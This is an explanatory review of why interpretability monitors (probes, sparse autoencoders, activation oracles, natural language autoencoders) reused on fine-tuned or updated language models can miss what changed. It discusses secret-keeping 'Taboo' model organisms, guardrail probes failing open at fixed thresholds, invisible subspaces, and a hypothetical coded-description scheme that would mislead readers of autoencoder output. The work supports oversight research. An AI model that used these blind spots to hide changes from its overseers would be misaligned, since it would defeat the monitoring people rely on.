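# Why interpretability tools reused across layers or model versions can miss what changed

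## The tools, and what it means to reuse them

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers have built tools that turn the intermediate numbers a large language model computes into something a person can use, such as a warning score, a list of concepts or a sentence of English. They fit almost every such tool to one layer of one version of one model. When a developer later trains the model further, a customer adapts it or an engineer compresses it to save money, the old tool often keeps running on the new version. It can work well on everything the two versions have in common and still give little sign of what differs between them.

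### Layers, activations and versions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most current models. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for a given token after a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

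A model's weights are the entries of the matrices inside its layers, and they store what the model has learned. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Training a checkpoint further produces a fine-tune, and the original checkpoint is the base model for that comparison, even if it was already a finished chat assistant. Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns becomes W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 8, A is 8 by 4,096, and 8 is the rank. W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A have 65,536 in total. Quantization is a different kind of update that stores the weights with fewer bits, and QLoRA trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantized model.

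A fine-tune keeps the shape of its base model, so one can run both on the same text and subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tune's at the same layer and token. The result is the activation difference.

### A model with a secret word

To find out what a tool misses, researchers need a fine-tuned model whose change they already know. They call a model deliberately given a known trait a "model organism". The Taboo models, named after the party game, are a simple example. They are chat models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it.

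Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, made the original twenty models by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with QLoRA at rank 8. Each has its own word, a single token from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints for three to five turns and a user guesses wrongly or asks for more. The researchers checked that no conversation contained the word, so each model had to infer it from what the hints had in common. For example, one of the "moon" model's own hints begins "I am a solitary traveler in the night sky".

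Later Taboo models differ in ways that affect comparisons between experiments. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained new models with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag". Each model's training data included 300 hint conversations, examples of resisting attempts to extract the word, and ten times as much unrelated chat as data that carried the secret. The researchers feared that a small, narrow dataset would artificially bias the activations and make internal tools look better than they are. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Bersia and Gaintseva built their models on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Some give hints and others refuse to discuss the secret, and the training mix is either all Taboo data or half ordinary instructions. Recovering the word from a model trained only on Taboo data is an easier test for a tool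 than recovering it from a model whose Taboo data was diluted with other material.

### What each tool computes

A linear probe reduces an activation h to one number, w·h + b. Researchers choose the vector w and the constant b by fitting a classifier to labelled examples. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, for example, Duan (2026) fits probes for harmful prompts, personal information and two other properties, using the last-token activations of up to 1,000 labelled prompts for each property. Developers who deploy a probe as a monitor or guardrail also set a threshold and flag any prompt whose score reaches it. On the "moon" model, a harmfulness probe can output only a harmfulness score, not a word.

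A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels during training. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, one for each latent, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

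where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, a column of W_dec, and λ sets the price of using it. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so that a few latents account for each activation. This is the one-layer case of the formula that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give for crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers or models at once. The dictionary in the first Taboo experiments has about 16,000 latents, all for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Training gives the latents no names. A person or another language model adds them afterwards, by looking at the texts on which each latent is strongest.

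The logit lens needs no training. It treats a mid-layer activation as if it were the output of the last layer, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It is a natural tool to try on a model that hides a single-token word, since the word may rank high at a middle layer even though the model never outputs it.

Activation decoders produce sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model with LoRA so that it answers questions about activations. The question arrives with placeholder tokens, and after the copy's second layer each placeholder's own vector h receives an activation v from the model under study, scaled to match:

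h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The roughly one million training examples cover questions about a chat model's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (is the sentiment positive, is the statement true), and predicting up to twenty tokens before or after the activation. All the training activations come from the base model. An auditor can then take activations from the "moon" model and ask, "What is the secret word?"

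A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) pairs a verbalizer, which writes a short description of an activation, with a reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model. After a warm-up on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, the two train together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction, and has no reference descriptions to learn from at this stage.

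Oracles and NLAs both rescale the input activation to a standard length, so only its direction can affect their output. If fine-tuning lengthened an activation without changing its direction, neither decoder could detect the change.

### The usual scores

AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.95, a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one in 95 of 100 random pairs.

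AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed monitor uses one, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a useful additional measure. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 80 of 100 harmful ones, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 0.80. After a model update, one can compute recall either by finding a new threshold that again flags 1% of harmless prompts or by keeping the old threshold and counting what it flags now. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but can push harmless prompts over the old threshold. They describe a guardrail as failing closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open when the rate falls to half or less.

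For tools that rebuild activations, the standard score is variance explained, which is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the tool's error is 3, the tool explains 0.70 of the variance. When the tool is used on a fine-tuned model, the average can come from that model or from the original. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, always use the original model's average and spread, which keeps the values comparable. They measure how far fine-tuning moved an activation on the same scale, and call this the activation shift. A shift of 0 means no movement, and a shift of 1 means about as much movement as the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

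Recovered prediction loss measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the tool's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Suppose the prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation set to zero and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The tool has then recovered (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss added by zeroing the activation.

### Why tools outlive the model they came from

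Labeling takes work, which is one reason people reuse these tools. Someone has to collect and check the examples used to train a probe, or name the latents of a dictionary. A new dictionary has new latents, and latent 9,000 may not mean what it meant in the old one.

Retraining a tool also takes compute, and the amount varies a great deal between tools. A linear probe takes almost none to refit once the labels exist. Karvonen and colleagues put the training time for an activation oracle at 10 hours on one H100 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and at 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reinforcement stage of NLA training alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on sixteen H100s. An auditor who receives a customer's fine-tuned model will rarely use that much compute to train a new tool. Torrielli,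 Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, remark that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would take more compute than the audit itself.

Shire and Kim describe a deployer who sets a threshold once, after which a supplier replaces the underlying model on a schedule the deployer does not control. Developers face the same problem with their own models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs are commonly used in audits before release, and that the ones Anthropic makes for its Claude models typically start from early snapshots in a model's training, so the version under audit may be a later one.

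"Reuse" covers two practices. In frozen transfer, researchers apply the tool unchanged to activations from a new source, such as a fine-tune or another layer of the same model. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, feed an NLA made for layer 24 with activations from other layers. In mapped transfer, a learned function first translates between the two activation spaces. Researchers can fit this function without labels by running the same texts through both models and pairing the activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use a variant in which fixed reference points, or anchors, give the probes a common coordinate system. Retraining, the alternative to both practices, fits the tool afresh on the new model. Resetting a monitor's threshold falls between reuse and retraining, since it changes one number but leaves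 the probe's direction the same.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose an auditor applies frozen tools from Gemma 2 9B to the "moon" model and reports that "the tools still work." This could mean three things.

Saying that reused tools still work could mean that they still do their old job. The harmfulness probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and the dictionary and the NLA still reconstruct most of each activation. AUC, recall, variance explained and recovered loss measure only this. A high value is good news for a company that wants its guardrail to keep working after an update, but it doesn't show whether the auditor would have found the secret.

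It could also mean that the tools' output changes when the model changes. To check, the auditor compares the tools' outputs for the base model and the fine-tune on the same prompts. Suppose the probe's average harmfulness score rises from 0.12 to 0.19. The probe has responded to something, but the auditor can't tell from a harmfulness score that it was a word game. Comparing a decoder's outputs takes more care because its text is randomly sampled, so two descriptions of the same activation will differ. The auditor has to know how much the output varies when nothing has changed.

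Or it could mean that a reader can tell from the output what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) graded this on a five-point scale for Taboo models. An auditor's report gets a 5 if it names both the guessing game and the word, and a 4 if it clearly identifies one of them. A guess that is only related, such as surfing and open water when the word is "ocean", gets a 2. A blind spot is a change that leaves a tool's output the same, or that alters the output without letting a reader identify the change.

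An audit depends on this last meaning, which is also the hardest to test because a decoder can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text alone. If the prompt already contains hints about tides and the night sky, the oracle could guess "moon" from those hints, so the answer is weak evidence about the fine-tune. A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is accurate as a human would read it either, as Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the words in every NLA description were swapped according to a fixed code, so that "moon" always became "bread", and the reconstructor undid the code before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction score would stay the same,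 but a human reader would wrongly conclude that the secret is "bread".

An oracle's failure to mention something is also ambiguous. Bersia and Gaintseva distinguish between what appears openly in a model's output, what a probe can decode from its activations, and what appears in an oracle's answer. If an oracle's answer never includes "moon", the word may be missing from the activation, or it may be present and decodable by a simple probe but left out of the answer.

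## Why a fixed tool can miss a change, in theory

A frozen tool is a fixed function of one activation, and that function discards most of its input. For a given layer and token, let h be the base model's activation and h′ the fine-tune's activation on the same text. Then

h′ = h + d

where d is the activation difference, which usually varies from one prompt to the next. A little algebra shows how much of d reaches a probe's score or a dictionary's list of latents.

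### What a linear probe registers

On the fine-tune, a probe's score is

w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

so the score changes by w·d, which is the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. If d is perpendicular to w, the score stays the same however long d is. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that a successor model's activations can therefore rotate without affecting a reused probe, provided they rotate in directions perpendicular to w.

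In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to w. When Shire and Kim drew random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the absolute value of their cosine with a probe's direction averaged about 0.012. A change of length 10 in a random direction would therefore move an activation by about 0.12 along w.

Adding probes helps only a little. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) define the probe-invisible subspace of a set of probes as the directions that none of them responds to. In a 4,096-dimensional space, four independent linear probes leave an invisible subspace of 4,092 dimensions.

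### Lost thresholds and lost rankings

When w·d is not zero, its effect depends on whether it is the same for every prompt. If it is, every score shifts equally, which leaves the AUC unchanged but can change which prompts fall above a fixed threshold.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful ones average 3 points higher. The AUC is 0.983. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 points above their average and catches 75% of harmful prompts. If an update lowers every score by 1 point, the AUC is still 0.983, but the old threshold now catches only 37% of harmful prompts. If the update raises every score by 1 point instead, the threshold flags 9% of harmless prompts.

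Real updates have come close to both cases. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed while moving from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Mistral AI. The share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. When they moved from the Mistral base model to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by 0.0058.

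A threshold that no longer works is easy to replace if the new score is an increasing function of the old one, because the ranking stays the same and some new threshold reproduces the old decisions. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the general result that a non-decreasing transformation of a score leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from ties. But if w·d varies enough between prompts to push harmless ones above harmful ones, changing the threshold can't restore the ranking.

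Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, constructed both failures with artificial data. Shifting all the scores equally left AUC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUC by up to 0.13. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones to tell the two apart. A slope near 1 with a non-zero intercept indicates a shift, and a slope well below 1 indicates a weaker signal.

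Most real updates seem to change the spread of the scores as well as their average. Shire and Kim tried to account for the new false-positive rate by shifting and rescaling the old harmless scores to match the new average and standard deviation. The resulting estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 17 of the 22 cases in their second round of tests where the rate had clearly changed, compared with 9 when they matched only the average.

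An auditor who compares directions can also easily miss a constant change. Researchers often find a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Varshney notes that any part of d that is the same on every prompt cancels in this subtraction. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. At every token before the user's message, d is therefore the same whatever the user asks. If the "moon" model from the previous section is always slightly primed for a word game, its harmfulness direction could still match the base model's perfectly.

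### What a frozen dictionary registers

A dictionary applies many linear readings at once, but it outputs only those that are large enough. Let eᵢ be the encoder matrix's row for latent i, and let uᵢ be the latent's decoder direction. In the fine-tuned model, the latent's input to the ReLU changes by eᵢ·d. If the latent is active in both models, its strength changes by the same amount. If it is inactive in both, its output stays at zero and doesn't show the change.

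Some dictionaries output zero for a latent until its input passes a learned threshold. Chopra (2026) applied dictionaries of this kind to Google's Gemma 3 1B in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. If the threshold is 2 and fine-tuning raises the input from 0.5 to 1.5, the latent's output is zero both before and after fine-tuning.

The reconstruction changes by the sum of Δfᵢ uᵢ, where Δfᵢ is the change in the strength of latent i. The rest of d ends up in the reconstruction error, h′ − ĥ′, which has no labels. Auditors seldom examine this error.

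Blasi Núñez and colleagues write that a tool with a fixed inventory, such as a dictionary, a probe or the logit lens, cannot express a concept outside what the inventory spans. But Chopra's largest dictionary has 262,144 latents for activations with 1,152 entries, so some weighted sum of the latents' directions will match almost any d. Dictionaries are limited instead because only a few latents can be active at once, their strengths cannot be negative, and the encoder has to pick the right ones.

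A better way of picking latents may not be enough either. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best latent strengths for each input. The procedure used the same learned directions and still failed to recover the true concepts in unfamiliar combinations, because many of those directions were wrong.

A dictionary can also represent a new direction using old latents that point partly the same way. If fine-tuning created a direction for "keep the secret", a frozen dictionary might show slightly more activity in latents labelled "passwords" and "riddles". The dictionary's output would change, but its labels would still describe concepts from the old model.

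### Why summary scores barely move

An auditor who does not know which direction to look in may start with an overall measure of similarity, which can stay high even when fine-tuning adds a new direction. Suppose an activation has norm (length) 100 and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular direction of norm 10. The new norm is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5, and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 100/100.5 = 0.995, an angle of less than 6 degrees. The lowest cosine Chopra found between activations before and after four kinds of fine-tuning was 0.96, which is consistent with a perpendicular addition of norm 29 to an activation of norm 100. Residual streams also contain a few coordinates with very large values, which, as Tsatsos warns, can dominate a raw cosine.

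Variance explained has a similar weakness. Suppose the base model's activations have a total variance of 100 and a dictionary explains 80 of it. Fine-tuning then adds a direction with variance 1, uncorrelated with everything else, and the dictionary explains none of it. The total rises to 101 while the explained part stays at 80, so variance explained falls from 80% to 79.2%. If the auditor instead divides the unexplained variance, now 21, by the original model's total of 100, the score is 79.0%. Either way, missing the new direction entirely lowers the score by only about one point.

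A direction with little variance can still strongly affect what a model does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step used them in the same way. Yet in the layer before that step, the simple feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%.

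Retraining the dictionary on the fine-tuned model would not necessarily solve this. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) observes that training on squared error favours high-variance features. The penalty on active latents adds to this bias. Suppose a new feature has strength s and a unit-length direction perpendicular to all the others. Representing it with a latent of strength f contributes (s − f)² + λf to the loss, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 when s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, using a latent for a feature whose strength never reaches 1 would not lower the loss.

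### Four kinds of change

Whether a tool can register a change depends on what fine-tuning did to the features the base model already had.

**An old feature fires in new contexts.** Here d is a multiple of a direction that the base model already used. Suppose the "moon" model activates the ordinary moon direction during a conversation about cooking. A dictionary's moon latent should detect this, and so should a probe trained to detect mentions of the moon. A harmfulness probe will not, unless the moon direction overlaps with w. Even with the right latent, the auditor has to run both models on the same prompts to notice that it is active on the wrong kind of text.

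The encoder is the weak point in this case because it learned from the combinations of concepts in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data in which, for example, concept 1 appeared with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. They then tested the dictionaries on concepts 1 and 3 together. The encoders recovered the concepts much less reliably in the new pairing, even though each concept had appeared in training.

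**An old feature's direction moves.** If a feature's direction turns by an angle θ, a tool that reads the old direction measures only cos θ times the feature's strength. If the strength is 10 and the direction turns by 40 degrees, the reading is 7.7, and a latent with a threshold of 8 outputs nothing. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model has lost the concept. Duan found that probes retrained after an update recover most of the lost performance, so the information is usually still there, but in a direction the old probe reads less well.

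Such turns harm a probe's rankings less than one might expect. Tsatsos considers the case where the two classes form round clouds of equal spread. If their averages are s standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probe that is off by an angle θ, the separation falls to s cos θ. In the earlier example, s was 3 and the AUC was 0.983. A turn of 30 degrees lowers that AUC only to 0.967, and a turn of 60 degrees lowers it to 0.86. The turns Tsatsos measured in real successor models were between 17 and 35 degrees. A good AUC on the new model is therefore weak evidence that the feature's direction has not changed.

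**The fine-tune gains a new direction.** This is the hardest case for a tool with a fixed list of features. A probe detects the new direction only to the extent that it overlaps with the probe's own direction, w. A dictionary leaves the new direction in its reconstruction error or spreads it across old latents. An activation decoder has no fixed list, since it can write any sentence, but it was never trained to match this direction with words.

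Fitting new probes on the fine-tune may not solve this, because a concept can be present in an activation even when no linear probe can isolate it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000 dimensions.

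**Later layers use the same activation differently.** If a LoRA fine-tune changes only the layers after layer 32, the two models have identical activations at layer 32 on any given text, so d = 0. A tool that reads only layer 32 can't detect the change, even if it is retrained on the fine-tuned model. The auditor has to read a later layer or look at the model's output. Text that the fine-tuned model writes offers an indirect clue, because its new words become input for the following tokens and so change the activations at layer 32.

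### Why a fitted map favours what two models share

In mapped transfer, the translation from the fine-tune's space to the base model's is usually the matrix M that minimises, across the paired activations, the total of

‖h − Mh′‖²

often with a penalty on large entries in M. This objective rewards agreement, and in a simple case it removes the change completely. Suppose the base model's activations never vary along a direction v, and the fine-tune adds s·v, where the strength s is unrelated to h. The best M is the one that deletes v, because then Mh′ = h exactly. The map gets a perfect score, and any tool applied after it gives the same output as on the base model. If v carried the secret word, the translation has removed it.

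The result is much the same if the texts used for fitting never trigger the change. The data then contain no information about v, so the penalty sets the map's weights for v to zero. But if s is correlated with something in the base model, the map uses s to predict that old content. For example, if the new direction is most active when a user asks a question, the map may turn that activity into extra evidence of a question.

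Procrustes alignment, a common alternative, allows only rotations and reflections. These preserve lengths, so they cannot delete v, but they may move it somewhere the old tool does not read. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by starting from random data and adjusting it to resemble a reference dataset. When the data was optimised for a linear-regression score, it captured the reference's largest component first and a smaller one only when the score was already high. With Procrustes, the smaller component appeared much earlier.

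A high similarity score is therefore a poor check on whether a map has kept the differences. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks computing both the simple and the complex feature scored as very similar to networks computing only the simple one. In a test from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), researchers deleted the smallest components of activations from BERT, an early language model. Centered kernel alignment, a popular similarity score, tracked the resulting loss of probe accuracy much worse than Procrustes did.

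In a related theorem, Lee and Kondor prove that if the linear probes on two models can produce exactly the same set of scores, then an invertible linear map relates the parts of the two activation spaces that those probes read. The theorem gives a good reason to expect probes to transfer, but it assumes that the models agree on everything the probes measure. It doesn't cover the invisible subspaces, where the models could still differ.

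### Where the argument stops

A frozen tool can still detect a change, because w·d is exactly zero only by coincidence. An auditor can measure even a small w·d by running both models on the same prompts and subtracting one score from the other, which removes everything the models share. But, as with the harmfulness score in the previous section, this single number does not identify what changed.

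Fine-tuning on a subject related to what the tool detects is also more likely to move activations along the directions it measures. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and separately on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They measured the average shift in the activations of harmless prompts, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. The safety data produced a shift of length 51 with a cosine of 0.041 to the harmfulness probe, so about 2.1 units lay along the probe's direction. Alpaca produced a shift of length 29 with a cosine of −0.001, so only about 0.04 units lay along it. Although both shifts were within three degrees of perpendicular to the probe, the share of harmful prompts flagged at the frozen threshold rose by 27 percentage points after the safety fine-tune and by 4 points after Alpaca.

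Dictionaries have many more directions, so a change has more chances to affect their output. In Chopra's experiments, the latents of a frozen dictionary changed far more than the raw activations, with cosine similarities as low as 0.557. We can conclude very little about activation decoders from the algebra. They pass the activation through many nonlinear layers, so a change in almost any direction could alter the text, and only experiments can show whether the new text is correct.

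## Experiments with probes kept unchanged after a model update

How often frozen probes fail in practice is an empirical question, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often degrades a frozen probe's performance. Tsatsos found that probes kept nearly all of their AUC after much heavier training, even though the direction separating the two classes rotated by up to 35 degrees.

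### Fine-tuning damaged many of Duan's probes

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four properties of a prompt. The first two probes detect harmful requests and personal information. The third detects high-stakes situations, using artificial prompts written from templates. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance monitor, separates requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Its prompts come from XSTest, a public test set that contrasts questions such as "How can I kill a person?" with "How can I kill a Python process?"

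Duan then changed the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety and refusals, and removing personal information from text. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the LoRA correction merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA fine-tune on safety data. The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at six layers, and Duan fitted each one five times on different subsamples. Some quantized versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and subsample.

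Quantization did little harm to the probes compared with fine-tuning. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the quantized cases, compared with 43% of the LoRA cases and 54% of the QLoRA cases. In about one in seven fine-tuned cases, AUC ended below 0.70, where Duan considers a probe unusable. This never happened after quantization. The contrast holds for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, with drops that large in fewer than 7% of quantized cases and in more than 35% of cases for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to keep a model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

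The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is harder to interpret because the QLoRA figure comes only from safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three datasets. Duan suggests that fine-tuning a quantized model is riskier than quantization or fine-tuning alone, but the difference in data could explain some or all of the gap.

Many of the 2,520 cases are also not independent of each other. Merging a LoRA correction into the weights barely alters what the model computes, and the probes failed in almost exactly the same cases on the merged and unmerged versions. The fine-tuning results therefore come mainly from four training runs on each of two models, which Duan measured many times. However, Duan repeated the safety fine-tune with different random seeds, and the median AUC changes differed by at most 0.024.

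The damage varied a great deal between properties. These figures cover all twelve updates, with 630 cases for each property:

| Property | Median AUC before the update | Cases with an AUC drop of at least 0.05 | Cases ending below 0.70 | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −0.089 | −0.067 |
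| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −0.014 | −0.117 |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −0.005 | −0.033 |

The personal-information probe accounted for 360 of the 768 large drops. It started with the lowest AUC, so it took the smallest decline to make it unusable. Duan adds that whether a text contains a specific piece of personal data is a narrow property, which the model may store along a low-variance direction that fine-tuning can easily displace, and that two of the seven fine-tunes trained the models on text containing such data.

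For the high-stakes probe, AUC understated the loss in performance. Its median AUC fell by only 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. The threshold for this measure was reset for the updated model, so the drop in recall comes from how the probe ranks prompts. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 300 prompts, roughly half of them negative. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows only one false positive, and a single unusual prompt can change recall considerably.

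In 42 of the cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also reports that many drops can be predicted in advance and that a map fitted without labels can repair them.

### Tsatsos's probes survived heavier training

Tsatsos took a probe from each of four base models, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and applied it to two successors of that model. One was the developer's own chat version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

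The probes separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, the same task as Duan's refusal probe. Their input was the model's activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw text, without chat formatting. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. For example, a probe could be trained on prompts about historical events and definitions, then tested on prompts about privacy. This is a harder test than holding out random prompts. AUC on the base models was between 0.878 and 0.931.

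The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. Tsatsos also measured the "safety direction", the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe prompts. Distillation rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees and chat training by 17 to 34 degrees. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

The result held on 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, which includes many harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes did worse there even on the base models, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, but applying them to the successor models changed those AUCs by only −0.015 to +0.053.

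A 30-degree turn was normal for these models. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned them by similar amounts. These results don't support the conclusion that distillation specifically altered how the model represents harm, but an auditor who measured only the safety direction might draw it.

Two qualifications make the result a little less reassuring. First, the measurements are imprecise because there are only eight groups and their training sets overlap heavily. The error bars for the distilled models extend to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that even these are too narrow. Second, the AUC was unchanged only relative to the base model. The frozen probe did worse than a new probe trained on the successor in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors separated safe from unsafe prompts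 more clearly than the base models did, which roughly made up for what the frozen probe missed.

### Why such a large turn cost so little

The round-cloud formula in the previous section predicts only a small loss. On the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, a new probe reached an AUC of 0.923, and the formula predicts 0.889 for a probe that is off by 31 degrees. The frozen probe did better, scoring 0.903.

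The other distilled models followed the same pattern. On the round-cloud assumption, the turn should have left the frozen probes with 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe could find, but they kept 88% to 98%. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and this can protect a frozen probe. Suppose that prompts within each class have a standard deviation of 1 along the probe's direction and only 0.2 along a second direction, and that the class averages are 3 apart along the first. An update then rotates everything by 30 degrees towards the second direction. The gap that the old probe measures shrinks to

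3 × cos 30° = 2.60

but the spread shrinks as well, to

√(1² × cos² 30° + 0.2² × sin² 30°) = 0.87

The classes are still 2.98 standard deviations apart, and the ranking is almost unchanged. If the prompts had varied equally in both directions, the spread would have stayed at 1 and the separation would have fallen to 2.60. However, the rotation moves every score about 13% closer to the midpoint, so a fixed threshold might flag fewer prompts.

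The safety direction can also turn because an update adds a new difference between the classes. If the class averages still differ by 3 along the probe's direction but now also differ by 2 along a perpendicular one, the line between them has turned by 34 degrees, but the old probe's scores stay the same. A new probe could use the extra difference, which would be consistent with the higher AUCs Tsatsos got from probes trained on the successors.

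Tsatsos treats this part of the analysis as exploratory because it uses four distilled models. The frozen probes kept more separation than predicted from the angle on two of the chat models and less on the other two.

### Reconciling the two results

The studies disagree partly because they tested different properties. They roughly agree on the XSTest task, which both include. Duan's refusal probe had a large drop in only 50 of 630 cases, and its median AUC fell by 0.005. Most of the failures Duan found involved properties that Tsatsos did not test.

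Probes for truthfulness also seem to stay accurate after an update. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the chat version. On Spanish-English translations, the base model's probe was more accurate, with 88.8% compared with 84.1%.

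But the property cannot be the whole explanation, because a third study used XSTest and found much larger losses. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and tested frozen probes at the same six layers as Duan. Average AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.098 on the smaller model and by 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger one. Quantization alone lowered AUC by at most 0.003 on the larger model. On the smaller model, it lowered AUC by 0.023 to 0.036, mostly at one layer.

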